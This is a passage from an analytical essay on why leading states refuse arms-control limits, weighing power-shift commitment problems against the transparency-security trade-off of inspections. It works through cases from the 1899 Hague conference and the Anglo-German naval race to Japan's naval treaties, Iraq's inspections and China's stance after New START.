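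Chadefaux mainly objects to the premise that the challenger will stop keeping its promises. He asks why states would bargain over territory but not over military strength. In his model, each offer divides both the territory and the military resources that will determine each side's chance of winning in the next round. War never happens in the model, however large or fast the expected power shift, because a state can give up enough of its strength to make its promises credible. He finds many examples of such bargains, including demilitarized zones and troop withdrawals. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

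This is a serious challenge to the leader's argument, but Chadefaux also explains when such bargains fail. Some capabilities come only in large units, so a state may have to give up either too much or too little. Knowledge, training and morale are hard to hand over, though he thinks they matter mainly alongside material strength. A state that disarms to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. For example, a challenger that scrapped missiles to compensate a technological leader might be unable to deter a hostile neighbour.

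Coe and Vaynman give a reason to think the leader could resume work in time. They find that with perfect monitoring, a deal is possible however large and sudden the potential power shift, as long as the monitoring itself does not change the military balance. Each side would see a violation immediately, and both would then be where they would have been without the agreement. In their main model only one side can arm, so the other cannot catch up during the pause, but they report similar results when both sides can arm and both accept monitoring.

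Monitoring helps the leader only if the limit covers the ways the challenger could catch up. A challenger might catch up without cheating, by studying published research or building up civilian industries that it could later use for weapons. The leader may also lose skills during a long pause, as its engineers move to other work.

Even if all four premises hold, the leader need not refuse every limit. It might be able to accept a series of limits, as in Fearon's thin slices, each small enough that the challenger could compensate the leader in advance. This is realistic for limits on the number of ships or missiles, but less so for a weapon that is useless until complete and decisive afterwards.

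### When the challenger refuses

A leader that is being overtaken often wants a freeze, which the challenger then has reason to refuse. If the challenger's new weapons would reduce the leader's claim from 60 to 45, again at a cost of 5 to each side, a freeze would deprive the challenger of 15 a year. The challenger would want payment for stopping, but would fear that the leader would end the payments once the challenger's programme had fallen apart.

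This leader is better able to compensate the challenger in advance. The challenger would lose 40 over the next three years (45 in lost gains, minus the 5 it saved by not building), and the leader has 60 in the first year to cover that loss. The leader can also threaten a preventive attack while it is still stronger.

But the challenger could spend the payment on weapons. Chadefaux finds that peaceful deals are harder to reach when the same resources provide both wealth and military strength. A rising state might have to slow its own economic growth to reassure a declining rival, and he suggests that China might not be willing to do this for its neighbours. A deal can also fail if the rising state cares less about the future than its rival does, because it then has little interest in making concessions now in return for a stronger position later. Fearon's model was more peaceful partly because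 he assumed that both states were equally patient.

A challenger may also refuse a limit that would leave the leader ahead, because it doubts the leader would show restraint. Suppose the leader will soon have a weapon that would let it claim 80 a year for three years. The leader promises to take only 65 if the challenger does not build its own weapon. Building one would use up 5, but would let the challenger hold the leader to 70.

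Over the three years, the challenger would get 105 if it accepted the limit and the leader kept its promise, 60 if it accepted and the leader broke its promise, and 85 if it built the weapon. It should accept the limit only if it thinks the leader is more than 56% likely to keep its promise. A leader that cared only about its share would break the promise, so the challenger needs some other reason to expect the leader to keep it.

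### Holding out, superiority and advantage

States can also refuse limits for reasons unrelated to a power shift, such as the hope of a better offer. In the four-year example, each side would like the whole surplus of 10 rather than a share of it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but each side also has more reason to hold out for good terms. Weisiger adds that governments are afraid of looking too eager. American officials, for example, would not want to make concessions that helped Russia in Ukraine in exchange for arms control. Hard bargaining can delay an agreement for years, but it is a less convincing explanation when a leading state rejects limits on any terms.

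Some governments refuse limits because they value superiority. The historian James Cameron's book *The Double Game*, as summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), describes how Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon struggled to reconcile their private convictions about the nuclear arms race with what the public expected. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) says that by 1963 Kennedy understood that even an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. His administration still stressed American superiority, partly to reassure West Germany and sceptics at home.

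Some of Cameron's evidence supports Coe and Vaynman's reply that someone who believes in superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible. When the Kennedy administration asked the Senate to approve a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the ban could increase the American lead, because the United States was better at the underground tests that would remain legal.

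A rival's concessions are less likely to persuade a leading state to accept a limit when its superiority is meant for another audience. Cameron argues that later administrations kept modernizing US nuclear forces partly to show nervous allies that the United States could still defend them. Soviet concessions could not easily have replaced that reassurance. The United States still signed several treaties during this period, so a belief in superiority seems to have influenced which limits it accepted more than whether it accepted any.

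Governments that seek an advantage may treat a treaty as temporary. Maurer describes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* how they can use one to postpone competition until conditions suit them better. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues that the Soviet Union did this with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, using it to hold back American technology in an area where Moscow was behind. He thinks arms control with China and Russia will fail because they want to replace the American-led order, which the United States wants to preserve.

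Opposed goals don't by themselves rule out a deal, since both sides can still gain by avoiding an arms race. Trachtenberg's accusation about the missile defence treaty is a stronger argument, but it still depends on a power shift, because a leading state that suspects its rival of using a limit to gain time is worried that the rival will catch up.

### Domestic politics

Domestic politics can determine whether a government expects its lead to grow. In 1969, Nixon's Defense Department wanted to build twelve missile defence sites, while the State Department wanted to stop construction. When Congress seemed unlikely to pay for more than two sites, Pentagon leaders began to favour limiting both superpowers to a low number. When they later believed Congress would fund four, Maurer reports, they demanded a four-to-one advantage. Their estimate of what they could build without a treaty had changed,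 although American technology had not suddenly done so.

Opposition at home can also block a deal that would benefit the country as a whole. In *No Losers*, Perkovich partly blames the decline of nuclear arms control on domestic politics that punish compromise. Arms manufacturers also have reason to lobby against a treaty, because the money it saves is income they lose. Weapons can have symbolic value too. Chadefaux gives the example of the 1930 assassination attempt on the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that many on the right saw as a betrayal. But challengers face these pressures as well, so domestic opposition alone does not explain why the state that is ahead would be the one to refuse.

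Chadefaux also worries that a government may sincerely agree to reduce its forces but be replaced by one that values them more and abandons the agreement. Vaynman is more hopeful in *Enemies in Agreement*, arguing that political upheaval in one country can lead to agreements by making other countries less sure of their beliefs about it.

The effect of new uncertainty depends on what countries previously believed about each other. Countries that trusted each other may have relied on informal restraint. When they become less certain, they hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of information. Countries that expected each other to cheat would previously have signed nothing. Once they start to doubt that the other side will cheat, they may risk an agreement if they can monitor it closely.

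The four-year example shows why close monitoring matters. A deal is worth 300 to the leader if the rival keeps it, compared with 295 from building immediately. If the rival breaks the deal and costs the leader a year, the leader gets 275, so it should sign only if it is more than 80% sure the rival will comply. If inspections would reveal cheating in about five weeks, a tenth of a year, the leader would lose only 2 by waiting instead of 20, and would need to be only about 29% sure. A leader that put the chance of compliance at 10% would still refuse, but it would sign if it raised its estimate to 50%.

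Vaynman opens with the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. That September, Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Soviet officials had noted that Reagan was in political trouble after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two countries signed the treaty in December, and Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped. She also draws on a dataset of agreements since 1713 and, according to reviewers of her book, on case studies of India and Pakistan and of Israel and Egypt.

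Her theory is mainly about whether a rival will cheat, so it explains the timing of agreements better than it explains why a leading state refuses them. Political turmoil in a rival state may persuade the leading state that the rival could keep its word. But that is a weaker reason to sign if the rival could catch up without breaking the agreement.

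## When inspection gives away too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that the transparency–security trade-off is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons. Their theory is the most serious rival to the power-shift account because it attributes the lack of agreements to what inspectors might learn rather than to how far power might shift.

### The model

Suppose state B could build a new weapon and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to work on the weapon. The periods are very short, so the work has only a small chance of succeeding in any one of them. A learns immediately if B succeeds. Before then, A may detect the work through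 its own spies and satellites, and inspectors would make detection more likely.

Without a deal, B works on the weapon, and A either tolerates this or fights. B also keeps inspectors out to stop them from learning things that would help A in a war, as Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix. B isn't trying to hide the work, which A expects anyway.

Under a deal, A gives B better terms if B agrees not to build the weapon. If A catches B cheating, it withdraws those terms, and both states go back to what they would have done without a deal.

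### When intelligence is enough

A deal can work without inspectors if B expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. In slightly simplified notation, Coe and Vaynman's condition is

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

The right side is what B expects to gain from one period of cheating, and the left side is the most that A can make B expect to lose.

- τ is the chance that A detects one period of unsuccessful work. Better detection makes a deal easier.
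- λ is the chance that the work succeeds in one period, so it measures how fast B can arm. Faster arming makes a deal harder. It also appears on the left, because B loses its better terms once A sees the finished weapon, but the effect on the right is larger whenever A needs to monitor B at all.
- G is how much more B could get with the weapon than it would get if A caught it. A larger gain makes a deal harder.
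- S is the bargaining surplus. A larger surplus makes a deal easier, because A can offer B more for complying.
- k is what one period's work costs B. A higher cost makes cheating less attractive.
- δ is the weight B gives to the next period, which is close to 1 when periods are short.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. In a war now, A could expect 60 and B 30, and the war would destroy the other 10. With the new weapon, B could expect 60. Each week of work on the weapon costs B 0.05 and has a 1% chance of success, so B would need about two years on average. Without a deal, A would attack immediately.

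The surplus is therefore 10, and the weapon would gain B 30. A week of cheating is worth 0.25 to B (1% of 30, minus 0.05). If A has at least a 1.5% chance of detecting the work each week, B's expected loss from being caught is at least as large as this gain, and a deal is possible. If the weapon would let B claim 90 instead of 60, A would need a 4.5% weekly chance of detection. If B needed only twenty weeks on average to build the original weapon, A would need a 10% chance.

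This reasoning suggests that some limits are easier to check than others. States have to watch a country with advanced nuclear technology more closely, because a secret bomb programme there is more likely to succeed quickly. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads would matter less. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons, since they are large and look different from civilian ships.

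### When a deal needs inspectors

If A's own intelligence is not good enough to deter cheating, B can admit inspectors. The deal must then meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter B from trying it. The security requirement is that the inspectors must not learn so much that A would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. More intrusive inspection makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder, and the two states cannot reach a deal if no level of inspection meets both.

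In the example, A could expect 60 from a war. Suppose inspectors would learn enough to raise that to 75. A would then want at least 75 to keep the peace. B would want at least 30, because it could get about that much by expelling the inspectors and starting work on the weapon. Together they would want at least about 105 out of 100, so no deal could satisfy both.

A would like to promise not to use what the inspectors learn, but B has no reason to believe it. The trade-off is therefore also a commitment problem, in which inspection itself causes the power shift. In the model, B can cancel A's advantage by expelling the inspectors. In practice, A would remember much of what they had seen, which gives B even more reason to keep them out.

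The trade-off is worse when inspectors have to visit many places, or places that hold other secrets. Nuclear explosive material is produced slowly, in a few large plants. Turning it into bombs is a smaller job that a state could do quickly at any of its military bases, so banning that step would require much more intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the nuclear deal between the United States and Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

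A closed society usually has more to lose from inspection, but a technological leader can also lose a lot. In 1951, the CIA compared what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn by inspecting the other. It expected the United States to learn more about general conditions, because Soviet society was so secretive. But it thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research, where Soviet intelligence was limited. A leader may therefore refuse inspection to avoid helping the challenger catch up.

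Governments do not always explain their positions on inspection honestly. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union does not seem to have refused inspections purely on principle, since in 1959 it accepted them in Antarctica, where they would not expose its forces.

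### Whether the size of the power shift matters

If inspections reveal nothing beyond whether B is complying, B can safely admit as many inspectors as A needs. Coe and Vaynman therefore find that a deal is possible in this case, however large and sudden the power shift, even if A could respond only slowly.

Fearon's and Powell's models imply the opposite, largely because they let B gain a lot of strength before A can react. Coe and Vaynman's proofs require the chance of success in any one period to be very small, so A can nearly always act before B finishes.

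The result fails if B can finish before A reacts. Suppose a week's work had a 50% chance of success and A needed a week to react. B could then expect to gain almost 15 from a week of cheating and could lose no more than 10, even if A was certain to detect it. If A could react within a day, B would be much less likely to finish in time, and a deal would be possible again.

A slow response therefore does not always rule out a deal. A deal can still work if A's response after detecting cheating would be as effective as it would have been had A never signed. Without a deal, A could have attacked or started its own programme immediately. If B can complete the weapon before A can do either, A gives up that opportunity by signing, and the original commitment problem returns.

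The model also assumes that nothing else changes while the deal lasts. A leader with a growing lead is in B's position, since its rival has to give it something in return for not building. Even perfect inspections cannot protect that leader if the rival catches up without breaking the agreement.

### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place while inspectors checked. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors and stopped cooperating in 1998, although it no longer had the weapons.

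Coe and Vaynman ask why Iraq did not prove this. The United States could not have relied on its own intelligence, which had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. Iraq had also kept its weapons experts and might have rearmed quickly. Only very intrusive inspections would have been convincing, but at the time the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him.

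The inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to his Special Security Organization, which concealed the weapons programmes but also protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to these requests would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

Saddam's fears had some basis. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes 1999 press reports that the United States had used the inspections to learn about his security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. American officials replied that Iraq was to blame for using the same organizations to guard its weapons and its regime. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United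 States had gathered intelligence but said everything it did was to support the inspectors.

*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based partly on captured Iraqi records, argues instead that Saddam stopped cooperating mainly because he concluded that nothing he did would end the sanctions. As early as August 1991, he complained that he had given up everything and received nothing in return. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The study finds that fear for the regime became more important later in the decade, especially from 1998, when Congress made removing Saddam US policy.

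This explanation fits Iraq's early behaviour better. In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons materials, along with records that could have proved the destruction. Passages from a CIA review that Time published suggest Iraqi leaders panicked when the inspections were more intrusive than they had expected. Iraq revealed much more in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law defected and told the inspectors about its past programmes. Saddam then had fewer secrets left to protect, although the inspectors were no less dangerous to him than before.

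Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders could not fully control their own officials, and that both new revelations and continued denial made the sanctions less likely to end.

The trade-off explains Iraq's choice of which sites to obstruct better than it explains the war. Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. But Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002, and the United States invaded anyway. President Bush had said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. Debs and Monteiro, writing on the website Duck of Minerva, see the invasion as mainly a preventive war.

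These explanations are partly compatible. Fear of a power shift could have led the United States to demand intrusive inspections, which Iraq resisted because they were dangerous. But Iraq was by far the weaker state, so its behaviour is weak evidence of why a leading state would refuse a limit.

### Armies and air forces between the wars

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor without inspectors, but failed to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to how easily states could expand those forces unnoticed. A factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. British officials regarded every German man of military age as a potential soldier.

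Inspectors could have solved this problem. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspection in any new agreement because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany would remain weaker.

Britain refused to allow inspections. In 1932, the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had also promised in the Locarno treaty to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers feared that inspections would show France how little the promise was worth. American officials worried that inspections would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

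These documents are good evidence that governments weighed secrecy against verification, but they do not fit the model perfectly. Britain feared that France, a friendly country, would lose confidence in it after seeing its empty stores, not that France would attack. The power-shift account is also relevant, since France would have needed less certainty about German forces if it had not feared that Germany would overtake it.

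Coe and Vaynman also consider whether states were simply trying to limit offensive weapons, but find little support for this in the records. Governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

In theory, the great powers could have done without inspectors by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. A total ban would have been much easier to check than a limit on military vehicles, but it would have done far too much damage to their economies.

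### Weapons with civilian uses

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so civilian use alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that limits on a technology depend on how easily states can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones and on how deeply it is integrated into armed forces and the economy.

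To judge whether the uses can be distinguished, they consider:

- whether military and civilian versions look different
- whether states develop them in different ways
- whether states deploy them differently
- how quickly a state could convert one into the other

A technology's integration can be judged by how many tasks it performs and how cheaply it can spread. States need more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. When a technology is highly integrated, inspectors are more likely to learn about other weapons and valuable commercial products.

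Vaynman and Volpe set out to cover every type of weapon and weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. They compare 24 technologies, which make 29 cases because some changed over time.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections |
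| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | Many agreements, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | Almost no agreements |

They call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

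Inspections give away less when a technology is kept separate from the rest of a country's military, as nuclear technology usually is. The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so other states need inspectors to find out which it is making. But because the plants are usually isolated from other military activities, inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology.

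Space weapons became harder to limit through arms control as space technology developed. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what Soviet ones were for. By the 1970s, satellites had many more military and commercial uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems.

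Long-range rockets became easier to limit. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s, it kept many missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had become larger and still used well-known launch sites. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites with making the SALT I agreement possible. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the growing differences between missiles and space rockets, citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described them.

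The overall pattern supports the trade-off, but only five cases fall in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies themselves and had to use their judgement when the signs conflicted. Some of the agreements they count were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. They also leave out other possible causes, including which state was ahead and whether its lead was growing, so their results cannot show whether a leading state would have accepted a limit that was easy to verify.

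Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the balance of power may matter more when a technology poses few obstacles to arms control. Long-range missiles are among the easiest weapons to distinguish from their civilian counterparts, yet the two observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States.

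## Rising powers that refused fixed ratios, 1899 to 2026

If relative power explains why states refuse arms limits, proposals for a freeze should come mainly from states with shrinking leads, and the states gaining on them should reject those proposals. Governments should also change their positions when their prospects change, as Russia did between 1899 and 1907.

### The Hague conference of 1899

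In August 1898, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called for an international conference to halt the growth of armaments. He presented the idea as humanitarian, but the historian Stevenson traces it to February of that year, when War Minister Kuropatkin told the tsar that a new kind of field gun would cost Russia 130 million roubles. These "quick-firers" absorbed their own recoil, so crews did not have to re-aim after every shot. Russian guns fired about one round a minute, and Kuropatkin believed Germany's newest gun fired six. He suggested that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree not to replace their artillery for ten years.

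Foreign Minister Muraviev thought that such a pact would leave both countries weaker than everyone else. He preferred limits on soldiers and budgets, which would be easier to monitor and would favour Russia because its standing army was already large. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, notes that Russia did not intend to upset the balance of power.

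Under the terms given in *The Two Hague Conferences*, an early history of the negotiations, no country would increase its army budget or the size of its peacetime forces at home for five years, and naval budgets would stay fixed for three. Colonial troops were exempt, and Russia wanted its forces in Central Asia and on the Amur to count as colonial.

The German delegate, Colonel von Schwarzhoff, replied that his people were "not crushed beneath the weight of expenditures and taxes". His better argument was that an army's strength depended on railways, fortresses and length of service as well as numbers, so a country could obey the freeze and still grow stronger. Its rivals might be able to respond only by adding troops, which the freeze would forbid. He also pointed out that troops in exempt territories close to home would certainly fight in a European war.

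This argument is about shifting power, but Germany is not the rising state in it. Germany was richer than Russia and was starting to build a large navy, but Russia had more people and much more room to improve its railways. A German officer could reasonably have expected the freeze to help Russia catch up.

Every member of the military committee except the Russian joined Germany in rejecting the troop limits, and Stevenson finds that Austria-Hungary, Britain, the United States and France all privately opposed arms limits. France had the best field gun in the world, and its leaders feared that Russia's plan would take away this lead, along with a chance to recover Alsace-Lorraine from Germany. Russia itself had decided to buy quick-firing guns by the time the conference met.

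Concern about status may have made Germany more hostile to arms limits. Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, describes the Kaiser as touchy about seeming to follow anyone else's suggestion, especially the tsar's. Concern about inspection seems to have mattered little. When delegates discussed a ban on new small arms, a Dutch delegate called it insulting to suppose that states would break their word, and the senior German delegate agreed that nobody doubted the states' good faith.

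### American objections to limiting invention

Russia also proposed a ban on new types of firearms and more powerful explosives. Delegates could not agree on what counted as new, since most new guns were improvements on old ones. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval strategist, said his government was unlikely to restrain invention, particularly in armour plate. The United States, Germany and Italy voted against specific limits on naval guns.

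Mahan also opposed a ban on shells that spread poisonous gas. No country had a working gas shell, so he argued that nobody could know whether it would be crueller than existing weapons. People had once condemned firearms and torpedoes in similar terms. He thought it illogical to forbid gas while allowing a torpedo to drown hundreds of sailors at night. The United States and Britain refused to sign the ban. Britain accepted it in 1907, leaving the United States as the only government still opposed.

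The commitment problem does not explain this refusal well. The United States had no lead in gas weapons to protect, and Mahan described American forces as too small to be worth discussing. Even a perfectly enforced ban would have closed off inventions whose value nobody could estimate. That uncertainty also made compensation difficult, because the Americans could not say what they would be giving up. The State Department's instructions also expressed the more familiar doubt that countries would keep such a promise in wartime.

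The history of bans on balloon bombing suggests that states find it easier to give up weapons that do not yet work. In 1899, balloons could not be steered, and the Hague conference unanimously banned dropping explosives from them. The ban lasted only five years because Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, argued that better balloons might shorten wars. By 1907, a French airship could fly around Paris at will. A majority renewed the ban, but France, Germany and Russia voted against it. Japan abstained because it saw little use in binding itself if other military powers remained free.

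### British offers to Germany

Russia left arms limits off the agenda for the second Hague conference in 1907. Its delegate said they would only provoke quarrels. *The Two Hague Conferences* mentions another explanation, that Russia wanted to replace what it had lost in its war with Japan. After that war, a freeze would have held Russia at its weakest, so its change of mind fits the power-shift account well.

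Britain took over as the main advocate of limits. It had the world's largest navy, but Germany was gaining on it. In 1906, Britain had also launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship armed almost entirely with heavy guns. The new ship reduced the value of older battleships, the type in which Britain's lead was greatest.

Britain made a modest offer at The Hague, under which governments would tell each other every year which warships they planned to build and at what cost, and might later agree on reductions. Germany, Austria-Hungary, Japan and Russia had already refused to discuss arms limits. The Spectator (1907) regretted the German chancellor's announcement of the refusal and assumed that Germany had "reasons of expediency". According to Duerr (2025), Germany argued in public that international law was not ready, that compliance could not be verified, and that the discussion itself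 could cause conflict. Germany's underlying fear was that an agreement would obstruct its own arms plans and endanger its security as Britain armed.

The complaint about verification looks like a pretext. Germany had not worried about verification in 1899, and in 1911 British Foreign Secretary Edward Grey suggested that the two navies exchange details of their shipbuilding. Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg, who could accept transparency much more easily than a limit, agreed and said that Germany's programme had always been open.

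In February 1912, the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a wider settlement. Germany was willing to slow its latest naval expansion, but it wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany found itself at war on the Continent. Britain would promise only that it would not join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The talks failed, and Germany went ahead with extra ships.

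The commitment problem fits this failure better than it fits any other episode in the naval race. Germany would have given up ships that took years to build in return for a promise of neutrality that Britain could break in a day. The promise would itself have shifted power, because Britain feared that if it stood aside while Germany defeated France, it would later face a much stronger Germany alone.

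Winston Churchill, who ran the Royal Navy, then tried to do without a treaty. In a speech of March 1912, reprinted in Wehberg's *Limitation of Armaments*, he told Germany how Britain would respond to each possible building programme over the next six years.

| New German battleships | New British battleships |
|---|---|
| 12, under the existing law | 21 |
| 14 | 25 |
| 15 | 27 |

Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added, and would cut its own programme if Germany cut first. Churchill suggested a shipbuilding "holiday" for 1913, in which Germany would not start three battleships and Britain would not start five. Germany would save at least £6 million. In March 1913 he proposed a one-year holiday for all countries, and he repeated the proposal in October. Wehberg reported that Germany had still not replied by early 1914.

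If Germany believed Churchill, it had little to gain by building. A naval holiday would have left the ratio between the newest battleships almost unchanged, while Britain's advantage in older ships kept shrinking. The power-shift account can explain Germany's silence only if German leaders doubted that Britain would keep paying for two ships for every one of theirs.

Germany also had reason to doubt that Britain would accept a fixed ratio. Churchill's standard was 16 British dreadnoughts for every 10 German ones, and in February 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, head of Germany's naval office, said he had no objection. But Churchill had said in 1912 that the ratio would have to rise as Britain's older ships aged. Tirpitz later applied the ratio to the two countries' planned battle fleets, 65 British ships and 41 German. Britain would need to build three ships a year to keep its fleet up to date, but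 Tirpitz complained that it had built 24 in the previous five years instead of 15. He invited Britain to make a concrete proposal.

Domestic politics is another explanation. Germany's naval laws set the size of the fleet in advance, which made it harder for parliament to cut the programme each year. A naval holiday would have reopened the argument over the fleet's size, which Tirpitz had already won. Some historians, following Fritz Fischer, also see the fleet as a way to rally support for the monarchy. Relative power explains the refusal of 1907 well, but by 1913 Germany was no longer clearly gaining at sea, and domestic politics probably mattered at least as much.

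### Japan leaves the naval treaties

Japan accepted the ten-to-six battleship ratio in 1922 and further limits on smaller warships in 1930. In 1934, it asked Britain and the United States to replace the ratios with a "common upper limit", the same maximum tonnage for all three navies. It also offered to abolish or reduce the ships best suited to attacking across an ocean, including battleships and aircraft carriers.

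Japan argued publicly that every country had an equal right to security. American negotiators replied that equal fleets would make Japan dominant in the western Pacific, since the United States had two oceans to defend. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. It walked out of a new naval conference in London in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of the year.

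Japan rejected a naval ratio that kept it behind, as a rising power might, but it is doubtful that Japan could expect to gain from an unlimited race. The United States had built far fewer ships than the treaties permitted, while Japan had stayed close to its limits, so the gap between their fleets was smaller than the ratios allowed. In March 1934, Congress authorized the American navy to build up to its full allowance. Without treaties it could build much more, and in 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70%.

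Some Japanese leaders had understood the danger of an arms race with the United States. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who accepted the 1922 ratio, knew that Japan could not afford one. The six-to-ten ratio helped Japan because it limited a rival that could build far more ships.

Japan's naval planners hoped to offset America's greater numbers with better ships. In 1934, they began work on what became the *Yamato* class, battleships with 18-inch guns. To match them, the United States would have needed ships too wide for the Panama Canal. The planners may therefore have expected a few years' advantage before American industry could respond. That prospect would make a freeze unattractive even to a country likely to lose a long arms race.

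Fear of inspectors cannot explain Japan's exit from the naval treaties, because the treaties required no inspections. Coe and Vaynman quote the Admiralty's view that it would soon hear of any battleship under construction. The Admiralty was too optimistic about the details, since Japan later managed to hide the size of the *Yamato*'s guns.

Domestic politics and status explain Japan's decision better than the commitment problem. Many officers found the lower ratio humiliating, and the 1930 treaty had turned the dispute into a national crisis. In 1932, naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai. Over the next two years, the navy minister forced leading supporters of the treaties into retirement, removing the people most likely to argue that Japan was safer with a limit.

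The commitment problem still helps explain why no compromise worked. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and feared that a superior American fleet would let the United States dictate its policy in China. The United States could not credibly promise never to use its fleet that way, and Japan could not credibly promise restraint if it gained naval equality.

### China and the end of New START

In 2019, the Trump administration began pressing China to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons. China refused. In June 2020, American negotiators put Chinese flags beside empty seats at talks with Russia in Vienna. The following month, Fu Cong, China's senior arms control official, said that China would gladly take part if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level.

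China's nuclear arsenal was much smaller than America's, but the gap was closing quickly. The US Defense Department estimated that China had warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024, and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The American stockpile remained at about 3,700. A freeze in 2020 would have left China with fewer than one warhead for every fifteen American ones, but four years later it had about one for every six.

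The power-shift account predicts China's refusal to join arms control talks, and China's public argument is compatible with that account. China says that its arsenal is too small to compare with those of the United States and Russia, and that the countries with the most weapons should cut theirs first. It repeated this position when New START expired in February 2026, saying that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage. But its internal deliberations are secret, so historians cannot compare its public and private reasons as they can for Germany in 1907.

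China may be building up its arsenal to challenge American leadership, as Trachtenberg believes, but it could also want more warheads for defence. If the United States struck first with accurate missiles, a small Chinese arsenal might have too few warheads left to get through American missile defences in retaliation. A freeze would be unattractive to China in either case, so we cannot tell from its refusal alone which motive matters more.

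Fear of inspection is a stronger rival explanation in China's case than in the earlier ones. A country with few missiles depends on hiding them, and inspectors who learned where they were could make a first strike easier. This danger should lessen as the arsenal grows. Both theories therefore predict that China will become more willing to negotiate as it approaches parity, which makes them hard to test against each other.

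China held one round of arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, then suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Fear of inspection cannot explain the suspension, because the talks involved no inspectors. It looks more like the hard bargaining Weisiger describes. He suggests that the more Americans stress the value of a crisis hotline, the more China can show resolve by not answering it.

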